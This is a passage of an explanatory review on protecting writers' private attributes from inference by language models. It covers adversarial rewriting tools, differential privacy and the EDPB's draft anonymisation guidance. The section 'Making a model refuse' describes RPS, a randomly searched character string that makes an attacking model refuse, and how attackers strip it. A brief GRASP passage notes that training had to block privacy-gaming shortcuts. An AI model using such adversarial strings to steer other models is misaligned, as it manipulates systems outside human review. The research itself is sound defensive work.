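In tests on 885 real Reddit texts in which people disclosed health conditions, RLAA reduced the attacker's accuracy from 49.4% to 11.4%. Without the arbitrator, accuracy fell to 15.9% and the rewrites preserved less of the meaning. On 525 synthetic conversations covering the usual eight attributes, RLAA reduced accuracy from 44.4% to 21.3%. Removing the arbitrator lowered accuracy slightly further, to 19.5%, but halved the score for preserving meaning from 7.1 to 3.5 out of 10.

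The health result is encouraging, but people in that dataset had disclosed their conditions, and a disclosure is easier to find than indirect clues such as a driving ban and a remark about strobes. The arbitrator can also dismiss a real clue. Three human annotators checked its decisions and found that it had rejected about 5% of genuine leaks with Llama 3 and 14% with another small model, Qwen2.5 7B.

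*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) instead trains a small model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to edit better. The model writes eight versions of a text, and a frozen copy of the model scores each version for privacy and usefulness. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of edit more likely. The researchers had to block several shortcuts, such as protecting privacy by writing almost nothing.

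In a test on 723 SynthPAI comments, the attacker model GLM-5 inferred 62.0% of the attributes from the original comments and 61.0% after Azure's masking. GRASP reduced this to 26.0%. More rounds of GRASP reduced it to 19.5%, but the score for preserving meaning fell from 0.61 to 0.42 out of 1. The standard loop reduced it to 36.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while preserving more meaning.

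GRASP hardly hid income. Across the 723 comments, GLM-5's accuracy on income was 56.1% before rewriting and 60.7% or 53.6% afterwards, depending on the number of rounds. GRASP did better than the larger models on a comment that reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days". The larger models replaced "paycheck" with words such as "income", which still suggests that the writer is short of money. GRASP wrote "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live", which is no longer about the writer. The researchers didn't test GRASP on health, which wasn't one of the eight attributes.

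### Keeping what the writer needs to say

The Whitby writer wants venues to warn people about strobes. An editor given that purpose could keep the mention of strobes and delete those of the festival, the steps and the driving ban. Shen, Xu and colleagues built such a system, IntentAnony, described in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026). A model identifies the writer's purpose and lists the clues to each attribute. It then limits how much the text may reveal about each attribute and removes clues that don't serve the purpose.

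The researchers ran their main experiments on DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared the system with the standard loop on the same model:

| Texts | Original accuracy | Standard loop | IntentAnony | Meaning kept, standard loop | Meaning kept, IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalReddit | 65.0% | 36.5% | 35.3% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SynthPAI | 60.7% | 33.4% | 41.0% | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On PersonalReddit, IntentAnony preserved much more of the meaning with no loss of privacy. On SynthPAI, it preserved more of the meaning but also revealed more. That trade is reasonable if the writer wants to reveal some facts, as the Whitby writer might, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish facts the writer chose to reveal from those the system failed to hide.

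A small edit can be enough to hide a private fact. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment about cooking ahead for "busy uni days", which reveals that the writer is a student. One model changed the phrase to "school days" and another to "academic days", but an attacker could still infer the writer's education from either. A third model wrote "weekdays", which hid the writer's education and left the rest of the comment almost unchanged.

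Many texts have no such easy substitution. On SynthPAI, Loiseau and colleagues found that a masking tool stopped the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from inferring the private fact in 9% of texts and scored 97% for keeping the original wording. The adversarial loop with GPT-5 stopped it in 64% but scored only 58% for wording. Rewriting with random noise stopped it in 95% but kept almost none of the wording.

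### Making a model refuse

The lowest reported attacker accuracy comes from a defence that leaves much of the evidence in the text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods, TRACE and RPS. TRACE is a version of the adversarial loop in which the editor also receives the words that a model weighted most heavily in its inference. RPS leaves the writer's words unchanged and adds a string of characters that makes the attacking model refuse to answer.

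To find the string, a program makes random changes to it and keeps those that make the model more likely to start its reply with "I", followed by "cannot" or "apologize". The program needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. The researchers had these for open models but not for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they could test only TRACE on those two.

| Attacking models | No defence | TRACE alone | TRACE-RPS |
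|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 41–57% | 18–36% | Under 5% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57–71% | 24–42% | Not available |

These ranges cover two sets of synthetic texts. The figures under 5% count every refusal as a failed attack, but Yan and colleagues calculate that an attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would raise accuracy to between 13% and 16%.

An attacker can also remove the string. Against Llama 3.1 8B, RPS cut accuracy from 57.1% to zero, but accuracy rose to 33.9% when the attacker first had GPT-4o clean up the text. Against Llama 2 7B, cutting up to 64 characters off the end raised accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%. RPS still helped in these tests, but only because the cleaning was imperfect. An attacker who removed exactly the added string would recover the original text.

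If the Whitby writer used RPS alone, the comment would still mention the goth weekend, the driving ban and the strobes. A person could read them, as could any model that ignored the string. Qwen2.5 7B often named an attribute even after starting to refuse, so the researchers had to find strings that steered it towards a wrong answer instead. The notice forbidding geolocation on a photo has the same weakness, since it also depends on how a particular model behaves, while deleting a clue removes it for every reader.

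### The argument from irreversible release

Even if a rewrite removes every clue that today's best model can find, there is a reason to doubt that it will stay safe:

1. A test of redaction shows only that a particular reader, with particular auxiliary information, failed to infer the protected facts.
2. Nobody can reliably recall a text once it is public, because other people may have copied it.
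3. Later readers will be more capable and may know more.
4. A text that passes the test today may therefore fail against a later reader.

The developers of these tools largely accept this conclusion. Staab and colleagues say their test can't guarantee anonymity against a more capable attacker or one with more background knowledge. Duan and colleagues say they can't guarantee protection against future models, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn that their measurements reflect current models.

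AI models have already inferred private facts from text written years before the models existed. In 2023, GPT-4 profiled Reddit users from comments that were at least seven years old, and an AI agent identified some AOL users from search histories that were about twenty years old. A later reader may also succeed without being more capable, because new auxiliary information has appeared.

Staab and colleagues found that larger Qwen models anonymised text better than smaller ones, and argue that progress in anonymisation can offset the growing threat of inference. That may be true for unpublished text, but a comment anonymised and posted in 2024 has only the protection that a 2024 model could give it, while the models used to infer facts from it continue to improve.

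### Can a better reader recover what is gone?

The strongest reply is that no reader, however capable, can recover information that is no longer there. Probability theory supports this. A reader who wants to know whether the Whitby writer has epilepsy should start from how common epilepsy is and update on the text:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this text if the writer has epilepsy / chance of this text if not)

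Suppose one person in 100 has epilepsy. If someone with epilepsy is 2,000 times as likely to write the original comment as someone without it, the probability that the writer has epilepsy rises from 1% to about 95%. If someone with epilepsy is only twice as likely to write the version about "lighting", the probability rises to 2%. If both groups are equally likely to write it, the probability stays at 1%. A better model can estimate these likelihoods more accurately, but when they are equal, even a perfect reader can't learn anything from the text about whether the writer has epilepsy.

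The reply is correct, but it only limits the argument. A later reader can do better only if the text still contains clues that the earlier one missed or underestimated. It's hard to know whether any remain, because an attacker's failure doesn't prove that there are none. Radiologists couldn't see a patient's race in an X-ray, even though the information was there.

Yan and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because they had several models attack the same rewritten texts. Here GPT-4o had rewritten the texts with the standard adversarial loop:

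| Attacker | Synthetic conversations, original | Synthetic conversations, rewritten | SynthPAI, original | SynthPAI, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 44.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 70.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 67.5% | 43.9% |

If rewriting removed all the clues, a stronger model should have little advantage over a weaker one. That nearly happened with the synthetic conversations, where GPT-4o's lead over Llama 2 shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 2.7. On SynthPAI, its lead shrank only from 26 points to 14, so the rewritten comments still contained clues that Llama 2 couldn't use. Testing those comments only against Llama 2 would have underestimated the risk from models released a year or two later.

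The models in this table all predate the end of 2025, and nobody can yet test the models of 2030. The results also cover only attackers who read the rewritten text by itself. If the Whitby writer complained about seizures in another post from the same account, even a perfect rewrite of this comment would not hide the condition.

It is also plausible that strong readers can use clues that have been disguised rather than deleted, but the evidence is weak. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a version of GRASP that lost points only when its practice attacker guessed correctly. They report that it learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, and that the stronger GLM-5 could still use the disguised clues. On their harder texts, GLM-5 scored 43.0% against this version after two rounds of rewriting and 37.7% against the full method after three. The gap is smaller when the number of rounds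 is equal. After two rounds each, the scores were 43.0% against this version and 43.6% against the full method, and after three they were 39.5% and 37.7%.

### What redaction does protect

Redaction works best on direct identifiers. Nothing else in a comment is likely to correlate with the writer's phone number, so once the number is gone, no future model can work it out from the text. An attacker who identifies the writer in some other way could still look it up. Redaction is also easy to check, which is why Staab and colleagues think it may still suit legal documents and patient records, where an editor must not change the meaning.

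Redaction also protects against casual readers. A colleague who searches for Priya's name won't find the masked comment, and most people who come across it won't try to work out who wrote it. This protection weakens as models become cheaper.

Redaction can protect a fact from a determined reader with a capable model only if it removes every clue to that fact. This is realistic when only a few words reveal a town, but much harder for sex, income or country, which a writer's topics and vocabulary can suggest throughout a text. Removing clues can also conflict with the reason for writing. The Whitby writer can hide the town by leaving out the festival and the steps, which don't matter to the complaint. But a request for strobe warnings has to mention strobes, and some readers will wonder why the writer wants them.

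## What differential privacy does and does not promise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. The limit holds however capable a reader is and whatever else they know, whereas a developer can test a rewritten text only against the readers available today. Computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it to protect results of the 2020 census. But it limits only the effect of a person's own record, so people can still infer private facts in other ways.

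Take a dataset D and a copy D′ that differs only in one person's record, which may hold different values or be blank. A randomised procedure M, such as a count with random noise added, turns a dataset into an output. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses ε (epsilon). No output can be much more likely with a person's real record than without it. A smaller ε gives more protection, and at ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data.

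### A complaint about a manager

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of employees who answer yes or no to whether their manager supports them adequately, after which the manager receives the totals. If the manager is sure that everyone else answered yes, the exact totals reveal how the last employee answered.

Suppose the system adds random noise to the number of "no" answers before releasing it. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which has an average size of 1/ε and becomes e^ε times less likely for each unit farther from zero. Since the true count is either 0 or 1, any number the manager sees is at most e^ε times as likely under one answer as under the other.

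With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance of a "no" could end up between 27% and 73%, and one who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. With ε = 0.1, the 50% estimate could move only to between 48% and 52%, but the noise would average 10, making a small team's totals useless.

More generally, with ε = 1, including someone's record can change the odds an observer gives to a fact about that person by a factor of at most about 2.7. This assumes that the observer already knows everyone else's records, as the manager did, or that people's records are independent. Otherwise the factor can reach *e*², or about 7.4. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) proves that, without either assumption, an observer's probabilities with and without the person's record differ by at most *e*^ε − 1. That limit is 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but at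 ε = 1 it is over 100 points and so has no effect.

No later analysis of the output can weaken the guarantee. Someone using a model built in 2040 might draw better conclusions from the noisy total, but that total would still have been almost as likely without the employee's answer.

Further releases from the same data weaken the differential privacy guarantee because their ε values add up. Ten releases at ε = 1 allow one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy".

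### The smoker who did not take part

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) describes a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Suppose an insurer thinks he has a 2% chance of developing lung cancer. Researchers then follow 10,000 other smokers, find that 1,500 of them develop it, and publish the count with noise added at ε = 1, which typically changes it by about one person. The insurer raises its estimate for Mr. S to 15%.

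This multiplies the odds by more than eight, but it doesn't break the limit of 2.7. The limit covers only how much Mr. S's own record changes the insurer's estimate, and he wasn't in the study. If he had taken part, leaving him out would have changed the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The harm to him comes from the finding about smokers in general.

Dwork tells the same story about a smoker called Mary and points out that the finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to quit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case. The first Cancer Prevention Study followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer can use that link to charge more to a smoker born in the 1980s, whose data can't have been in the study.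 Kifer and colleagues conclude that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if the person's own record caused it.

### Why no useful release can prevent every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal that would have protected Mr. S. Under it, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet this goal if there is no limit on what else the attacker may know.

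They illustrate this with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose exact heights are private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That reveals little by itself, but the attacker can combine it with the average to work out her exact height. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006), which contains an earlier version of the proof, stresses that the attacker can do this whether or not Gross is in the database. That observation led to a guarantee that a publisher can actually give, about the effect of being in the database.

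The proof generalises the example:

1. A useful release must contain something its readers could not have predicted.
2. Someone who knows the data can turn that unpredictable part into a secret key.
3. That person uses the key to encrypt a private fact and gives the attacker the encrypted message as auxiliary information.
4. The message looks random until the attacker sees the release, computes the key and decrypts the fact.

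For instance, suppose the private fact is the digit 5 and the release will yield the key 7. The message is the last digit of their sum, 2. Without the release, the fact could be any digit from 0 to 9. With the release, the attacker knows the key is 7, so the sum must be 12 and the fact must be 5. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this, because some methods of making a key produce the same key even when the answers vary slightly.

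The example of the smoker is a better practical reason than the proof to give up on Dalenius's goal. Dwork and Naor call the attacker in their proof "arguably contrived", and few people need to worry that someone will encrypt their secrets with statistics that haven't been published yet. But ordinary knowledge, like the encrypted message, can reveal a private fact once the statistics are published. The fact that Mr. S smokes revealed little about his health until the study came out.

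Wang, Wang and colleagues object in *Inferential or Differential* (2012) that hints like the one about Gross are already revealing. Telling someone that a person has had ten times as many HIV tests as average invades that person's privacy, even if the listener doesn't know the average. This is a reasonable criticism of the example but not of the proof, in which the message by itself is close to random.

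Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) accept the proof but dispute the common view that it makes all limits on inference hopeless. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* shows that a publisher can protect facts that are hard to guess, such as details particular to one record, while releasing patterns that hold across the population. Mr. S would still pay more, because the link between smoking and cancer is one of those patterns. The publisher also has to make assumptions about the distribution the data came from, which ordinary differential privacy doesn't require.

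### Is a correct guess a privacy violation?

Bun and colleagues were responding to a dispute over the census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions seemed as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

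Bun and colleagues, who include three of the inventors of differential privacy, replied that the system had worked as intended, preserving a statistical relationship between surname, place and ethnicity without exposing anyone's census form. The prediction for a voter would change if the voter moved across the country or took a new name, so they consider it a prediction about the pattern, not the individual. They argue that to call it a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

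The experiment doesn't show a failure of differential privacy, but a voter who wanted to keep their ethnicity private is just as exposed if the prediction comes from other people's forms. The fact that the prediction depends on the input doesn't protect the voter either. GPT-4 would have named a different city if the Reddit commenter had complained about a different kind of junction, but it still worked out where that commenter lived.

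Wang and colleagues criticize differential privacy using the example of a hospital database that answers counting questions. An observer knows that Alice is in it and knows her sex and ZIP code. Of 100 women in the database with that ZIP code, 99 have HIV. With noise at ε = 1 on each count, the observer would still estimate the share at 99%, give or take about two percentage points according to the paper's formula, and conclude that Alice probably has HIV. The observer would reach the same conclusion if Alice's record were removed, because 98 or 99 of the other 99 women have HIV.

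More noise helps only if the group is small. At ε = 0.1, the typical error for 100 women is about 20 points, which would make the estimate much less reliable, but for 1,000 women it is again about two. The example also gives the observer a large advantage by assuming they already know Alice is in the database, which differential privacy can hide.

Defenders of differential privacy had argued that people can't control what others' records reveal about them, even if they live in a mountaintop cave. Wang and colleagues reply that the hospital can control what it publishes, and that patients gave it their data because they trusted it to protect them. This argument works better for Alice than for Mr. S. A hospital could withhold counts for one ZIP code with little harm to medicine, whereas suppressing the link between smoking and cancer would lead to deaths. European guidance on anonymisation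 treats inference as a separate risk, even if a publisher regards such inferences as legitimate.

### When people's records are correlated

The guarantee is most misleading when many people's records reveal the same fact. Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised this objection in 2011. In their example, as Saeidian and colleagues describe it, a patient called Bob has data that match those of many other patients. Suppose Bob and 99 others either all have a condition or all don't. The count is then 0 or 100, and noise with an average size of 1 can't hide the difference. Leaving out Bob's record changes the count by at most one, so the release satisfies differential privacy, but anyone who knows that the 100 records match can tell whether Bob has the condition.

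Such correlations occur. Kazan and colleagues note that treating records as independent may be unreasonable when a dataset covers a contagious disease. Family members also share genes, so a DNA database can reveal facts about someone whose sister's DNA is in it.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later helped write the 2022 paper that defines a breach by whether a person's own record caused it. Under that definition, the only breach Bob suffers is the small effect of his own record. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) recommends comparing what an observer believes before and after the actual release, which avoids imagining a dataset with a fabricated record. By that measure, Bob loses almost all his privacy.

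This before-and-after measure is called inferential privacy. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) worked out when differential privacy also limits it. They use a number ν (nu), defined so that a release can multiply the odds on a person's data by at most e^ν. The table applies their results to a release with ε = 0.1:

| Relationship between records | Limit on ν | Largest factor by which the odds can change |
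|---|---|---|
| Independent | ε | 1.11 |
| Identical twins, otherwise independent | 2ε | 1.22 |
| Weakly correlated, with δ = 0.5 | 2ε/δ | 1.49 |
| 100 identical clones | 100ε | About 22,000 |

For weak correlations, Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how strongly each person's record can influence every other person's, given what the observer already knows. If the influences on each person total at most 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. As the largest total approaches 1, δ approaches zero and the limit on ν grows without bound. Above 1, there may be no useful limit. When the correlations are positive, adding ordinary Laplace noise to a sum is enough to produce the worst case.

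A policy-maker who knows that the correlations are weak can therefore limit inference by choosing a small enough ε. The smoking study is unlikely to meet this condition, because before anyone knew that smoking causes cancer, each smoker's illness was evidence about every other smoker's risk. Across thousands of people, these influences can easily add up to more than 1. The result is most useful when observers already know the general patterns and the release adds only details about individuals.

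### Training a model with differential privacy

A language model learns from examples by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings. A method that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 limits how far any one training example can push those settings and adds noise to each adjustment. It uses a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition. (This δ has nothing to do with Ghosh and Kleinberg's.)

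Differential privacy protects the training records by limiting both memorisation and attacks that try to detect whether someone's data was in the training set. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues note in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) that this guarantee holds however many questions people ask the finished model.

They also describe a 2022 experiment in which Yue and colleagues planted five phrases containing private information in a set of Yelp reviews. A model trained in the ordinary way reproduced four of them. A model trained at ε = 4 reproduced none, even when a phrase had appeared 100 times. This is much stronger protection than the mathematics guarantees. If each copy counts as a separate record, the limit for 100 copies is e⁴⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee any protection in practice.

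Sarkar and colleagues had less success with medical notes. They trained three language models on real notes with differential privacy and used them to write synthetic ones. Even at ε = 1, identifiers reappeared in 27 of 1,304 notes. More reappeared without differential privacy, but among the private models the number didn't consistently rise with ε. Identifiers may have reappeared because a doctor's or hospital's name can be in many patients' notes, so a model can learn it even if no single note has much effect. A common surname may also turn up by chance. Either way, the synthetic notes didn't meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification.

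The phrase "trained with differential privacy" means little without the value of ε and a definition of a record. One earlier study of medical notes used ε = 23, which allows a factor of almost ten billion. If a record is a single note, the bound at ε = 1 for a patient with five notes is a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Actual leakage may be far below these limits, but only testing can show that, as with redaction.

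### Text that arrives after training

Even with a small ε, a model can infer facts about a person when someone types that person's text into it. GPT-4 could place the commenter in Melbourne because it had learned that drivers make hook turns there. Many documents mention this, so a model could still learn it if training limited the effect of each one. The link between hook turns and Melbourne is like the link between smoking and cancer, and the commenter is in Mr. S's position. The comment wouldn't need to be in the training data, and the noise added during training doesn't hide it.

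The same is true of simpler models. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. An attacker who knows the recommended dose and some background facts about a patient can infer sensitive genetic markers, because the model used them to choose the dose. The attack can work even on a patient who came to the clinic years after training ended. The paper therefore proposes a separate defence for when the model is in use, which widens the range of private values consistent with the model's output.

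### What noise would cost a writer

A writer could apply differential privacy to a text before sharing it by treating the text as a dataset with one record. Any two texts the writer might have written would have to be almost equally likely to produce any given output. With ε = 1, the output could multiply a reader's estimate of the odds that the Whitby writer has epilepsy by at most 2.7, however capable the reader was. But the same limit would apply to everything else in the comment, so the reader could hardly tell whether the writer was complaining about strobes or parking.

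Suppose the writer has only 1,000 possible messages to choose from. The highest average chance of the right one getting through is

e^ε / (e^ε + 999)

With 1,000 possible messages, the right one gets through 0.27% of the time at ε = 1. Raising that to 90% requires ε = 9.1, which lets a reader's odds about what was written change by a factor of about 9,000. Real comments have vastly more than 1,000 possibilities, so the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy is even worse for them.

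Practical tools often relax the definition so that only texts with similar meanings need to produce similar outputs. This preserves more of the content but gives weaker protection against a reader trying to work out which of two very different texts produced an output. Even so, the noisy rewriting that Loiseau and colleagues tested kept almost none of the original wording.

Noise also cannot fully hide a person's epilepsy if their request for strobe warnings remains readable. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that protected data may still reveal a private attribute if the data remains useful for a task correlated with that attribute.

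### A narrow guarantee or a broad test

Suppose a model is trained with differential privacy at a small ε, and its training data includes the Whitby comment. No attacker could ever learn much more about the writer from that model than from one trained without the comment. But anyone who finds the comment online could paste it into the same model and ask what condition the writer has.

Adversarial rewriting addresses that broader harm by removing clues from the comment itself, but the evidence that it works comes only from the attackers that researchers have tested. A method as broad as rewriting and as certain as differential privacy would have to block every inference by every attacker, which Dwork and Naor proved impossible for anything useful. Narrower protections can still be worth having, as long as they match the harm. A hospital that releases a model trained on patients' notes has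 good reason to use differential privacy, because the model could expose those notes, but the guarantee won't protect a later patient whose note someone pastes into the model.

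## When European law treats data as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. An organisation that uses personal data must have a legal basis, tell people what it is doing and respond if they ask to see or delete their data. If the data is anonymous, the organisation can publish or sell it without meeting these requirements.

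Unlike the US rules on medical notes, the GDPR has no list of details that an organisation can remove to be sure its data counts as anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft test, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, to update its guidance from 2014. The details could still change following a public consultation that closed on 30 October 2026. EDPB guidelines aren't law, but the regulators who enforce the GDPR usually follow them.

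### Identifying someone without a name

The EDPB asks whether the data relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. The data is anonymous if either answer is no. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one example, several websites send an advertising company details of the pages people visit, under codes derived from their device settings. The company doesn't know who anyone is, but it can show each person different ads, so the data is personal. At a stakeholder event, some participants wanted the EDPB to reconsider this view of identification, while others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies use them to target individuals (EDPB, 2026).

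The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. An organisation can usually disregard a method that is impossible, illegal or far too expensive. A contract that forbids re-identification counts for less than a law, because the parties can change or ignore it. In *Schrödinger's data* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin questions whether this goes further than the courts have gone. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

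### One dataset, two holders

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, handled the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Deloitte never received the database linking the codes to people, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB, and the SRB went to court.

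In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that coded data isn't automatically personal for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments and sent them to Deloitte with codes in place of names. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could look up the codes, but might not be for Deloitte if the coding prevented it from identifying the commenters. The SRB still had to tell the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify them then.

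The EDPB applies this approach with two limits. If a company analyses data on another organisation's behalf, the data is personal for the company whenever it is personal for that organisation. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify people in it, the data can be personal for the holder too.

Capable models reduce the differences between holders in their ability to identify people. Deloitte lacked the key to the codes, but a free-text comment can reveal who wrote it. The EDPB counts a method as available to an organisation that could easily hire someone else to carry it out. A model can now do this work for very little money, so an organisation's lack of skill is no longer a good reason to treat data as anonymous in its hands.

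Lack of access to other information can still prevent identification. If a comment contains no clues to its author, no model can work out the name behind a random code, so only someone with the SRB's database could identify the author. But if all the other information needed is on the open web, almost anyone who holds the data could identify the people in it.

### The three criteria

The EDPB uses three criteria, adapted from the 2014 guidance, to test whether people are identifiable. A record here means everything in the data known to relate to the same person. The first two examples in the table are as reported in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026).

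| Criterion | When data meets it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Nobody's record has a unique combination of values | Five patient records, each with a different combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset | A shop's sales records match a public website where customers list their board games |
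| No inference | Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data | Two salary totals reveal what one engineer earns |

In the salary example, a company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and the five on one team earn €480,000 of that, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

The EDPB says that a successful attack on one person can be enough for data to fail its test for anonymity, but the attacker needs to be reasonably confident of the result. If a method guesses employees' salaries and gets one right, but nobody can tell which, the data still passes. By that reasoning, Jiang and colleagues' simulated attack on medical notes would not make the notes fail, because the attacker couldn't tell which guesses were right. An attack that finds fewer people but lets the attacker tell which results are right is more serious under this test. The EDPB doesn't set a minimum precision.

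### What "no inference" means

Published summaries of the third criterion conflict. The law firm Sidley says in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the criterion concerns deductions accurate enough to identify or single out a person. PPC Land suggests that a dataset can fail the criterion because of an inference about someone who was never in the dataset.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls an inference specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, the inference must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must rely on the data being tested and be one that could not be drawn from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarises these conditions accurately.

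Sidley's version is too narrow because colleagues may already know who the sixth engineer is. The two totals then reveal only the engineer's salary, but the data still isn't anonymous. PPC Land's version is too broad, as another of the EDPB's examples shows. A bank uses anonymised records of old loans to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal, because the applicant was never in them.

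If it isn't clear where an inference came from, the EDPB suggests removing the person's record and checking whether the inference still works. The data on the engineers fails this test, because without the sixth engineer both totals would be €480,000 and nobody could work out that salary from them. The cancer study passes, because it would reach practically the same conclusion without Mr. S, the smoker from the example about differential privacy. Without this exception for general patterns, the criterion would come close to Dalenius's goal, which no useful release can meet.

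The draft is less clear about cases like Alice's, where 99 of the 100 women in a hospital database who share her ZIP code have HIV. Removing Alice's record barely changes the inference that she probably has HIV, so this comparison suggests that the data passes. But the data would fail under other wording from the EDPB, which warns about inferences where one value appears in "an overwhelming number of matching records". The EDPB also defines the population at large as a large group whose characteristics are estimated from a sample, whereas the hospital recorded each woman's diagnosis.

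### Two approaches, and what happens after a failure

An organisation can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between the people who might get the data and assumes that if identification is possible, someone will do it. Under the contextual approach, it considers what each of those people could realistically do. The simplified approach is more cautious than the law requires, so the EDPB says that critics can't use it to prove an organisation is breaking the law. The contextual approach is more exact, but an organisation may overlook someone who could identify people, so the EDPB recommends a safety margin. An organisation can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if it finds a problem.

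Data that meets all three criteria under either approach counts as anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further:

- If a record is unique, the organisation checks whether anyone could use it to single out a person.
- If someone can link a record to other data, the organisation checks whether the combination identifies anyone and, if not, tests the combined data against the criteria again.
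- If someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference, there is much less room for a reprieve, because the inference by definition concerns an identifiable person and relies on the data.

PPC Land describes an example in which cinema-goers answer 30 free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the data can still be anonymous because nothing in the answers points to a particular person. That may be true of short answers about seats and popcorn, but it is less certain for long opinions about films, since Lermen and colleagues matched some Reddit users from their film opinions alone.

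### Better models and repeated assessment

The EDPB expects AI to make identification easier. It notes that most known identification techniques already run on ordinary computers, and that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost further, including the time needed to gather public information from many sources.

The EDPB also warns that AI models and synthetic datasets can fail the inference criterion. A model fails if someone can prompt it with a few details about a person and obtain new facts that come from training data about that person. GPT-4's guess about the commuter stuck at a hook turn doesn't make the model personal data, because the guess combines general knowledge with the commuter's comment. The comment could fail the criterion, though, if the commuter is identifiable.

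Organisations have to consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" as well as today's tools. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and the organisation controlling it is responsible for what it does with the data from then on. The EDPB therefore calls periodic reassessment good practice, but sets no schedule and doesn't require organisations to reassess data that passed under the 2014 guidance.

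Models can improve too quickly for an annual review to catch. In Desai and colleagues' test on Reddit comments, Claude's success rate nearly doubled in less than two months. Published copies also can't be recalled after a reassessment, so anyone planning to publish data has to allow for future improvements in models beforehand.

### A forum archive

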